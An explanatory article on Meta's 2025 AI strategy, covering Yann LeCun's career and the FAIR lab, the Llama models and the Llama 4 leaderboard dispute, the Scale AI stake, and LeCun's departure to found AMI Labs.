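# Meta's 2025 superintelligence push and Yann LeCun's departure to found AMI Labs

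## Who is Yann LeCun, and what was his research lab at Meta for?

In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, paid nearly $15 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta also put all its AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which focused mainly on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In November Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and the founder of its research lab, said he was leaving to start a company. People connect his departure to the changes in June because he had long argued in public that such models would never reason and plan as humans do, and because the reorganisation had put him under Wang, who was 28, as Smith reported in *The rise of Yann LeCun* (2025).

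### From cheque reading to the Turing Award

LeCun, a French computer scientist born in 1960, has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, when most of the field thought they were impractical. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training means adjusting the weights until the network produces the right outputs. In his 1987 doctoral thesis, LeCun proposed an early form of backpropagation, now the standard method for working out which way to adjust each weight. After a year with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, he joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988, where he developed his best-known invention, the convolutional network.

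LeCun needed a network that could recognise a handwritten 7 anywhere in an image. A network that connects every pixel to every unit has to learn what a pen stroke looks like separately for each position. A convolutional network instead slides a small filter, a grid of learned weights, across the whole image and records how well each patch matches it. Because it uses the same filter at every position, it has far fewer weights to learn. Filters in the first layer detect edges, and later layers combine edges into corners, loops and finally whole digits. The technology company NCR built LeCun's system into cheque-reading machines from the mid-1990s, and according to Smith, the system at one point processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States.

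Wider success took another two decades. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun recalled that convolutional networks took over image recognition within months in 2013, and that carmakers then used them for automatic emergency braking. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He has taught at New York University (NYU) since 2003.

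### LeCun's terms for joining Facebook

Facebook first approached LeCun for advice on getting into deep learning, and its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked whether he would join. LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science, which he was then directing, that he had declined and suggested other people. He was happy at the university, wanted to continue neuroscience and robotics work that he could not do in industry, and did not want to move. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, called about creating a research lab, LeCun repeated, "I'm not leaving NYU and I'm not leaving New York." Facebook accepted both conditions. LeCun kept his professorship part-time, and the lab's New York office was up the street from his university office.

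LeCun's third condition concerned publication. He told Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, that his first question about the job was whether Facebook would make its work public. "Nobody has a monopoly on good ideas," he said to Zuckerberg, who replied that the company already gave away much of its software. LeCun was still using that line more than a decade later, in his conversation with Manyika.

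Facebook announced the lab on 9 December 2013, with LeCun as its head, as Lever reported in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013). The lab became known as FAIR, which first stood for Facebook AI Research and later for Fundamental AI Research. It began with teams in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, and opened a Paris office in 2015.

LeCun spent twelve years at the company, five as FAIR's founding director and seven as chief AI scientist, according to Fortune (2025). After he changed titles in 2018, other people ran the lab. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, began directing it in 2023, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). LeCun no longer managed the lab's staff or budget, though he remained the company's most famous scientist and Zuckerberg listened to his advice.

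### What FAIR was for

In 2013 LeCun said his research goals were to build intelligent machines and to understand human intelligence. He did not expect to achieve either soon. He told the NYU Center for Data Science that earlier waves of optimism in AI had ended with researchers finding that they had been driving in fog towards a brick wall. He expected deep learning to produce plenty of useful applications in the short and medium term and acknowledged that these were much of what interested companies like Facebook and Google, though the lab's own mission was longer-term.

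LeCun modeled the lab on Bell Labs. He told Manyika that the method is to hire the best people, give them the means and a good direction, and then leave them alone, because a manager who steers researchers closely will get only the results he expected. Publishing was part of this method, and LeCun had practical reasons for it as well as a scientist's attachment to openness. Outside reviewers catch errors that people inside a company are too impressed or too polite to challenge, and good scientists will not join a lab that forbids them to discuss their work. A sound idea may also take twenty years to reach a product, if it ever does, and papers and citations reward researchers and help managers judge the work in the meantime. He acknowledged that the case for publishing weakens as work moves towards application, where the know-how is specific to one company's systems and a competitor could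 use it.

A product team, by contrast, builds a particular thing for users by a deadline, and the company judges it by whether the thing ships and people use it. FAIR's PyTorch shows the difference. PyTorch is a software library for building neural networks. A programmer describes the network in ordinary code, and the library does the calculus that training requires. FAIR researchers released it in 2017 for anyone to use for free, including competitors. It earned no revenue of its own, but outsiders tested and improved it, and it gave Meta a standing among researchers that helped the company hire. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun credits free tools, including PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow and Jax, with much of the field's speed, since they let everyone reproduce and extend everyone else's work.

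The arrangement was comfortable while AI stayed in the background at Facebook, and hardly anyone needed to ask whether a lab planning twenty years ahead should also build products for the next year. Goldman reported that the company used AI to rank posts and find content that broke its rules, and had no large plans for a chatbot.

### Language models, open weights and superintelligence

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the text that actually followed and adjusts the network's billions of weights to make that text more probable. After training on a large part of the internet, the network can continue almost any text. To write an answer, the program picks a probable next piece, adds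 it to the text and runs the network again.

A network trained only in this way continues text, which is not always helpful, so developers train it further. Experts write good answers for it to imitate. People also rate its outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. For computer programs or mathematical proofs, a machine can check the outputs instead. The resulting network can answer questions and carry out tasks.

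The weights are all that this expensive process produces, so whoever has them has the model. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, on its own servers and charged for access. A company that publishes a model with open weights lets anyone download it, run it on their own machines and adapt it with their own data. Meta called this "open source", and most of the press did too. The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term for software, objected in October 2024 because Meta withheld the training data and restricted some uses. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, compared the objectors to people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music. Google and Microsoft had switched by October 2024 to "open weights", which is a more exact description of what Meta released.

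Superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans at most or all intellectual tasks, though newspapers have often used the word more loosely. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's June 2025 article *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race* explained it as AI "more powerful than the human brain". A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means human-level AI. LeCun dislikes the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, and he prefers "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI) for the kind of intelligence that animals and people have. But he told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would some day equal humans in every domain, and his disagreement with Meta's later strategy was about how to get there.

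### ChatGPT, the GenAI unit and Llama

Meta released chatbots before ChatGPT came out, but they went badly. BlenderBot, released in August 2022, generated replies saying that Donald Trump was still president. In November, FAIR released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, which produced fake references and fluent text about the benefits of eating crushed glass. The researchers took it down after three days of criticism. Twelve days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was very popular with the public even though it also produced false information.

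Zuckerberg had spent the year on the metaverse, his project for virtual and augmented reality. The New York Times (2023), citing a person familiar with the conversation, reported that LeCun warned him in the lunch queue at headquarters, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, that services like Facebook and Instagram could become extinct. LeCun said Meta should match OpenAI's technology and also work on an assistant that could act for people on the internet. That evening Zuckerberg told him he was probably right. The episode suggests LeCun wanted Meta to work on language models. He evidently thought a company could need them as products even if they would not lead to human-level intelligence.

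FAIR researchers in Paris had already nearly finished a model called Genesis. Meta's lawyers and policy staff resisted releasing it. They reminded Zuckerberg of the years of hearings and bad press that followed the 2016 election, and the chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead, warned that an open release could draw scrutiny from regulators. In late January 2023 Zuckerberg decided to reorganise parts of the company and move hundreds of employees to speed up the work. In February Meta released the Paris model as LLaMA, later written Llama, to approved researchers only. About 4,000 received it at first, and Meta got more than 100,000 requests. Within days someone had posted it on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download it.

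Right after that first Llama, Zuckerberg brought together people from across the company, including FAIR, to form the GenAI unit, which would build generative AI (AI that produces text or images). Ahmad Al-Dahle, a former Apple executive who had been working on metaverse products, led the unit. He told Goldman his job was to develop state-of-the-art models and get them into products at record speed. Meta now had two AI organisations, and the GenAI unit would make the successors to FAIR's first Llama.

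The leak had revealed demand that surprised Meta's leaders. Law firms and health companies wanted a model they could adapt and keep on their own premises, and researchers wanted one they could inspect. So the executives argued every week over whether to publish the weights of Llama 2. Opponents asked how Meta could charge for something it had given away, and who would be responsible if criminals used the model for hacking. In June two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to criticise the first release. LeCun and Pineau wanted to publish the weights. LeCun later said in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* that the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, did too. LeCun argued that outside developers would improve the model faster than Meta could alone. He also argued, Fast Company Middle East reported, that wide access was the only way to keep a small group of Silicon Valley engineers from controlling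 the technology.

Zuckerberg sided with them. On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. The licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which in practice meant Meta's largest rivals. Giving the model away cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Meta makes its money from advertising and does not need to sell access to a model. Zuckerberg made this point in 2024. He also never wanted to depend on a competitor's AI the way his apps depended on Apple's and Google's phones.

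For about two years the policy worked. Meta released the Llama 3 models in April and July 2024, and the largest matched or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. By that November, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that over 90% of the open models in use derived from Llama. Meta was clearly the leading supplier of open models, even though downloads don't measure users and Lambert's figure is one person's estimate. Chinese labs have since taken the lead.

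### LeCun's own part in Llama

Other researchers at Meta built Llama, though many people assumed that LeCun had, because he was Meta's best-known scientist and defended it in public. In a post on X on 27 November 2025, which Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025) summarises, he wrote that about a dozen researchers at FAIR in Paris made the first Llama, that the GenAI unit made Llama 2 to 4, and that his main contribution was pushing for the open release of Llama 2. His own research since 2018 had been on learning from video, planning, and world models, which predict how a situation will change.

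Other accounts differ slightly on his role in the first Llama model. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had almost nothing to do with the language models since the original Llama, so he may have had some involvement in that one. In a later podcast, summarised in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he said he had no technical influence on Llama. The accounts agree that he influenced how Meta released Llama 2 but did not design or train any of its successors, including Llama 3 and the disappointing Llama 4, released in April 2025.

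In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR into the same part of the company as the GenAI product group, and LeCun, Pineau and Al-Dahle all began reporting to the chief product officer, Chris Cox. Zuckerberg also gave FAIR the task of developing human-level AI. Pineau told Goldman that it made "a lot of sense" to have the lab near the apps, since some of its research was already reaching Meta's products within a few months.

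## What went wrong with Llama 4?

By the end of 2024, Llama had made Meta the leading supplier of open models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. ETCentric's *Meta Unveils Multimodal Llama 4 Models, Previews Behemoth* quotes the view that with this release "the entire AI landscape shifted". The release was a particular problem for Meta because developers who wanted a free model they could adapt now had a strong alternative to Llama. Meta had also reportedly postponed Llama 4 several times because the model missed the company's targets on technical benchmarks, according to The AI Economy's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025).

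### The April release

On Saturday 5 April 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still training. All three use a mixture-of-experts design, in which parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them to run for each token (a word or word fragment). Maverick has 400 billion weights, but each token passes through one shared expert and one of 128 others, so the model uses only 17 billion weights to process it. This greatly reduces the computation needed to produce an answer, although the whole model still has to fit in memory. Scout also uses 17 billion weights per token, out of 109 billion. Behemoth uses 288 billion out of nearly two trillion, and Meta trained the smaller models partly to imitate its outputs.

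Meta claimed in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, and that its results were comparable to those of DeepSeek's V3 on reasoning and coding, with less than half the active weights. Scout's main attraction was its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which Meta put at 10 million tokens, up from 128,000 for Llama 3. The unfinished Behemoth outscored GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several maths and science tests. However, Meta claimed the lead only among "non-reasoning models". The early Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

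### What independent testers found

Maverick did respectably at Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same tests on many companies' models. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that Maverick scored 49 on the firm's index of seven tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind GPT-4o at 50 and the latest DeepSeek V3 at 53. Scout scored 36. The firm then changed its marking to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", which raised Scout to 43 and Maverick to 50. Both models also cost up to ten times less to run than GPT-4o.

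The Llama 4 models did much worse on long texts. Fiction.live tests models with questions about long stories, which require keeping track of what has changed and which character knows what. At 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% right, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. That length is about one hundredth of the context window Meta had advertised for Scout. Meta's evidence for a window that long came from easier tasks that can be done without following a plot, such as retrieving a particular item from a long text and predicting the next token in a long body of code. Meta had trained Scout with a context length of only 256,000 tokens.

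Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the GenAI unit, blamed the reports of uneven quality on early setup problems. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, he wrote that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and that outside services would need several days to get them running properly. This plausibly explains some of the complaints, and the revised scores from Artificial Analysis show how much a technical detail can matter. But the most damaging dispute was about a leaderboard and had nothing to do with faulty installations.

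### How LMArena turns votes into a rating

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website that began as a university project and became the most closely watched ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. If the site simply counted wins, a model could rise by facing weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength β and assumes that

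P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. LMArena multiplies each strength by about 174 and adds 1,000, which produces numbers like the Elo ratings of chess players. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes. For evenly matched models, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) puts the rating's standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, at about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. More votes reduce this error, but the rating still measures only what visitors like, and people may prefer a long, friendly answer to a short one that is just as good.

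### The model Meta submitted

Meta reported an LMArena rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place, and said the rating came from "an experimental chat version". This version, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one people could download, and testers soon noticed that the downloadable model behaved differently.

On 8 April, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

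LMArena's style control setting adjusts ratings for the estimated effect of length and formatting on votes. With it on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena then tested the version of Maverick that Meta had released, which ranked 32nd by 12 April. Older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranked above it, according to AINews. The rankings somewhat exaggerate the difference because many models had nearly the same score, but the released model was clearly too weak to compete for second place.

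LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models, as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had labelled the model experimental. But the leaderboard carried no notice that the result did not apply to the free download. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

### Twenty-seven private variants

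Later that month Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of LMArena that used about two million votes and covered 243 models from 42 providers. The paper reported that LMArena let companies test unreleased models under code names and publish only the score of the one they chose. It acknowledged that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and submits its own models to LMArena.

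*The Leaderboard Illusion* bases its count of these private models on a much smaller set of data, 5,864 contests run on the site between January and March 2025 in which the anonymous models were asked who they were. On the main leaderboard, 27 models identified themselves as Meta's, with code names such as "goose" and "deep-inertia". The paper lists all 27 and another 16 from a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. Google had 10 private models and Amazon 7. The method is approximate, because a model can be wrong about who made it, and another 14 private models could not be attributed to anyone. LMArena disputed many of the paper's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but not its count for Meta.

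A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score can gain points by luck, even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose that 27 variants each have a true rating of 1,300 and that LMArena measures each with a standard error of 10 points. Most of the measured ratings will fall between 1,290 and 1,310. Any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of being rated more than 20 points too high, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 27 will be. On average, the best of them scores about 1,320, which is 20 points above its true rating. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error falls to 6.3 points and the expected gain to about 13.

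Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it occurs even without private testing whenever people pick the top score from many noisy ones. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it inflated the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points on 14 benchmarks. The example above assumes that the errors are independent. Variants of one model often make the same mistakes on the same questions, in which case 27 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculated that 27 related variants can be equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. With five, the gain in the example would be about 12 points.

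Singh and colleagues estimated a larger advantage. In their simulation, where the variants differed in true quality, the best of 20 came out about 50 points ahead. (A summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants, which is inconsistent.) LMArena replied that the simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. Its own simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena added that this gain would disappear as new visitors voted on the published model, and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for.

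LMArena hardly disagrees with Singh and colleagues about the effect of luck alone. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula Singh and colleagues use gives an upper bound of 18 points, and the exact average is about 14. The dispute is about real differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, argues that these should not count as bias, since helping a company find its best model "is part of a benchmark's job".

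This answer is fair if the variant that wins the most votes is also the best model in other respects, but it may not be. A company can make a model better at pleasing LMArena's visitors without improving much else, and new votes won't correct for that. Singh and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model on varying amounts of LMArena data. With none, it won 23.5% of comparisons with an older Llama model on prompts taken from the site; with LMArena data as 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that an AI model had judged the comparisons, so the result does not directly show how human visitors would have voted.

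Chance probably explains little of Maverick's thirty-place drop. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, their ratings differed by 17 points, with only four other models between them. The obvious explanation for Maverick's drop is that Meta had submitted a different model from the one it released.

LMArena, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its April 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that offers early access to a model on the platform to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Scores earned before release remain preliminary until the model receives enough new votes. Companies may still test several variants in private.

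### Did Meta cheat?

Critics accused Meta of three different things, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

The most serious charge was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions used to evaluate it. The rumour came from an anonymous post reproduced in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. The poster claimed to have asked to resign over the practice. Al-Dahle replied that the charge was "simply not true and we would never do that". An anonymous post is weak evidence, and nothing in the LMArena affair supports the charge, since LMArena's rankings depend on new votes from visitors, which a model cannot memorise in advance.

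Meta did use different versions of the model for different tests, as LeCun told the Financial Times when he was leaving the company. He said the "results were fudged a little bit" and the team "used different models for ...", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His statement is compatible with Al-Dahle's, though many people took it as a confession that contradicted him. Al-Dahle denied training on test sets, while LeCun was talking about which models were tested. Meta's own announcement confirms LeCun's claim for LMArena, but the only evidence for other benchmarks is his word, and he had not worked on Llama 4.

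The remaining charge is selective reporting, that Meta tested many variants and published only a flattering score. There is good evidence that it tested many and published one, but the other scores are still private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta picked the highest or how much it gained by choosing. LMArena allowed the practice, and other companies did it on a smaller scale. Meta can fairly be blamed, however, for advertising a downloadable model with another model's rating.

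### Behemoth and the GenAI unit

Meta never released Behemoth, though a strong version might have repaired some of the damage. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a set of notes on the models, that the company abandoned it because it performed poorly. The failure was expensive, since Meta had trained Behemoth on 32,000 processors and more than 30 trillion tokens, and it left the company without the model that was supposed to compete with the best from OpenAI and Google.

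LeCun partly blamed Zuckerberg for pressing the AI teams to move too fast, according to Windows Central's *Former chief AI scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang young and inexperienced*. He also criticised the product teams, telling the Financial Times that researchers had offered them new ideas and "really cool stuff" but they chose what was safe and proven. A company that does this falls behind, he argued. LeCun was hardly neutral, since he had founded the research lab whose ideas the product teams passed over.

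LeCun is also the main source for how Zuckerberg reacted. In the same interview, as reported by The Decoder, he said that "Mark was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and that Zuckerberg then "sidelined the entire GenAI organization". LeCun said this months later, as he was leaving Meta, but it fits with what Zuckerberg did next. In June, about ten weeks after the release, Zuckerberg had Meta buy a stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive to lead a new organisation above the GenAI unit.

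## What did Meta get for nearly $15 billion in Scale AI?

Scale AI sold training data to companies that build AI models, including Google, OpenAI and Meta itself, according to Metz (2025). Alexandr Wang started the company with Lucy Guo in 2016, when he was a first-year student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He dropped out to run it and was for a time the world's youngest self-made billionaire, according to Paoli (2025).

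### What Scale's workers produce

Scale's early work was simple. *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) describes contractors, mostly in poorer countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines, labelling images or answering easy questions for pennies per task. Once models could write coherent text, and especially after reasoning models appeared, developers wanted harder material. The most lucrative data now comes from people with doctorates who write down each step they take to solve a problem. One example could cost as much as $100, according to a Reuters report carried in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025).

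Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at answering questions about medicines. Scale finds a nurse and asks her whether someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, can take ibuprofen for a headache. She writes that they should usually avoid it, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The developer adds her answer to the training text, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each word of it more probable after that question.

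The nurse can also compare two answers that the model has written, A and B, and pick B. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The Bradley–Terry formula behind LMArena's ratings usually turns these scores into the probability that a person will prefer B. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if B is two points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices people made. The language model then answers thousands of new questions, and the reward model scores the answers. Further training makes the high-scoring kind more likely, so the nurse's judgment affects answers to questions she never saw.

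Orders for this kind of data can reveal a company's plans. A lab that suddenly wants thousands of worked chemistry problems is probably trying to make its model better at chemistry. Customers also gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work with, Ada Derana reported, which is why Scale's ownership mattered so much.

### The deal of 12 June 2025

Under the agreement Meta and Scale announced, Meta would hold 49% of Scale, which would remain an independent company, and the two would "substantially expand" their commercial relationship, according to Fortune (2025). Meta's shares carried no voting rights. Scale valued itself at more than $29 billion.

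Wang moved to Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. He took about ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber Eats executive, became interim chief executive.

Scale's owners got Meta's money and kept their shares, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported. This was unusual because a startup normally keeps an investor's money to spend on growth, while owners who are paid in an outright purchase give up their shares. The arrangement suggests that Scale issued new shares to Meta. If so, someone who had owned 10% of Scale would afterwards own 5.1%, and would receive $1.43 billion if Scale passed on a full $14.3 billion. Scale may have kept part of the money, since *Meta Befriends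 Scale AI* describes a plan to distribute only "some of the funds".

### How much Meta paid

Scale called the investment "significant" but did not reveal its size, so the published figures came from unnamed people. SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang departs to join Meta* (2025) noted that two of them gave Reuters the most common figure, $14.3 billion. A figure of $14.35 billion also appeared. The Information had reported $14.8 billion before the deal was final, and Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) cited sources who said Meta would pay around $15 billion in cash.

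The best evidence is Meta's quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the period to 30 June 2025. It records $13.79 billion "out of the total consideration" as the cost of the shares. Dividing each figure by 0.49 gives the implied value of the whole of Scale.

| Amount | Source | Implied value of Scale |
|---|---|---|
| $13.79 billion, shares only | Meta | $28.1 billion |
| $14.3 billion | Reuters' sources, in SiliconANGLE | $29.2 billion |
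| $14.8 billion | The Information | $30.2 billion |
| About $15 billion | Axios | About $30.6 billion |

The $14.3 billion figure best fits Scale's stated valuation of "more than $29 billion". The Information reported a valuation of $28 billion, which fits the amount Meta booked for shares but not the $14.8 billion price The Information also reported. The higher totals may include payments for something other than shares, such as data or the people who moved. Meta did not itemise the rest, which is about $0.5 billion if the total was $14.3 billion and $1 billion if it was $14.8 billion.

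According to the same filing, Meta spent $15.2 billion in cash on shares in all private companies, including Scale, in the first half of 2025. With purchases it had not yet paid for, the total was $15.9 billion, about $2 billion more than Meta booked for its shares in Scale.

### Why Meta did not buy the whole company

Large technology companies had recently made several deals of this kind, in which they got the people they wanted from a smaller company without taking over the rest of the business. In 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the chatbot company Inflection AI, along with some of his colleagues. Inflection's investors got an immediate return, and the company continued in a smaller form. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, and Amazon with Adept AI.

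Meta also had an antitrust reason to avoid a takeover. The US Federal Trade Commission was trying to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and the trial had ended on 27 May, about two weeks before the Scale deal. (The court ruled for Meta in November.) US law generally requires companies to notify regulators before a large purchase of voting shares, but not of non-voting ones, so a non-voting minority stake invited less scrutiny, although Axios pointed out that regulators could still object. The non-voting stake also let Scale tell Google and OpenAI that Meta did not control it. Meta told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had no "significant influence over Scale AI's operations", even though a Meta executive now sat on Scale's board.

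The antitrust motive is an inference from the deal's timing and structure. Meta's public explanation was that the companies would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models" and that Wang would work on superintelligence.

### Customers pull back

Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million there in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the first reports about the deal, five people told Reuters that Google planned to leave. It had been spreading its orders among more suppliers for over a year, but now wanted to move all its key contracts. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also backing away.

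The deal probably did not cause Scale to lose OpenAI as a customer, though it may have made the loss final. Right after the announcement, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the company would keep working with Scale, saying that acquisitions were bound to happen and that OpenAI did not want to "ice the ecosystem" over them. Days later a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out, but told Metz that this had started before the deal because OpenAI needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. OpenAI had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor's purchase, but Forbes had already reported that OpenAI had been reducing its work with Scale for months.

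Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Scale's competitor Handshake, said demand had tripled overnight, and the head of Turing, another competitor, reported $50 million in potential new contracts within two weeks. Both executives were also promoting their own companies. Scale replied that smaller competitors were spreading false claims and that its commitment to protecting customers' data had not changed. In June 2025, customers were worried about a possible leak but did not allege that one had happened.

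### A leader, a data supply or a blow to competitors

Sources close to the negotiations told Reuters that Meta's main aim was to get Wang to lead its new superintelligence unit, as Verdict reported. The price gives this some support. Investors had valued Scale at $13.8 billion in 2024, which made a 49% stake worth $6.8 billion, and Meta paid about $7.5 billion more than that. Part of the premium may reflect growth, since CryptoRank repeated a report that Scale was on track for $2 billion in revenue in 2025. But much of Meta's money was about to go to Scale's other shareholders and would not make the business more valuable, so a buyer interested only in the business had little reason to accept those terms.

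Wang had experience training and evaluating models, but he had run a supplier and had never led a lab that built leading models. LeCun later called him inexperienced. However, Wang's company had supplied most of the leading labs, so he presumably knew roughly what kinds of data they were buying. Meta could benefit from that general knowledge without seeing any customer's files.

Data is a weaker explanation for the price, although Meta gave it as one of the deal's two purposes. Meta was already a customer and could have ordered more data without buying any shares. Lord estimated that each leading AI company spent around $1 billion a year on human data, so $14.3 billion would have covered about 14 years at that rate. Meta also kept using Scale's competitors after the deal. AI companies commonly buy from several suppliers, so this does not show that Scale's data was poor, but Meta evidently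 did not regard Scale as a replacement for the others. *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* (Zeff and Temkin, 2025) reported that the partnership was "showing signs of fraying" by the end of August. Ruben Mayer, one of the executives who had moved with Wang, had left Meta after two months.

If Meta wanted to take a supplier away from its competitors, as some people suspected, the deal was an expensive way to cause a short disruption. Ryan Kolln, who runs the data company Appen, compared it to an oil pipeline exploding between Russia and Europe, but he was describing customers quickly finding other supplies. Google talked to several of Scale's competitors in the same week. Scale also said it wanted to keep its other customers, and Meta, which owned 49% of Scale, would lose money if they left.

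The evidence therefore suggests that Meta mainly wanted Wang, and that a larger data contract was a useful addition. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how Meta divided the price between the two.

### Scale after Wang

In July 2025 Scale cut 200 full-time jobs, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Droege told employees that the data-labelling business had hired too many people too quickly, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*. He planned to hire in the parts of the company that sold AI applications to businesses and governments. In September he made the same case publicly in his first interview as interim chief, reported in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025).

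Scale survived, despite predictions that it would collapse. It told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, a record and up to 15% more than the year before, but only about half the $2 billion forecast. In a review of the year, Scale AI (2026) claimed that its data business had done best in the second half, after the Meta deal, and had become profitable. It also reported "over $1B in new business", which seems to mean newly signed contracts rather than revenue. Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, described a billion-dollar annual run rate, meaning revenue over a year at the current pace.

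These totals include what Meta bought under the larger contract, so they do not show how well Scale kept its other customers. The growth in applications is easier to credit to Droege's strategy. Applications revenue more than doubled in the second half of 2025, and the US defence department awarded Scale two contracts together worth nearly $200 million. By July 2026, Scale expected applications revenue to exceed data revenue within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

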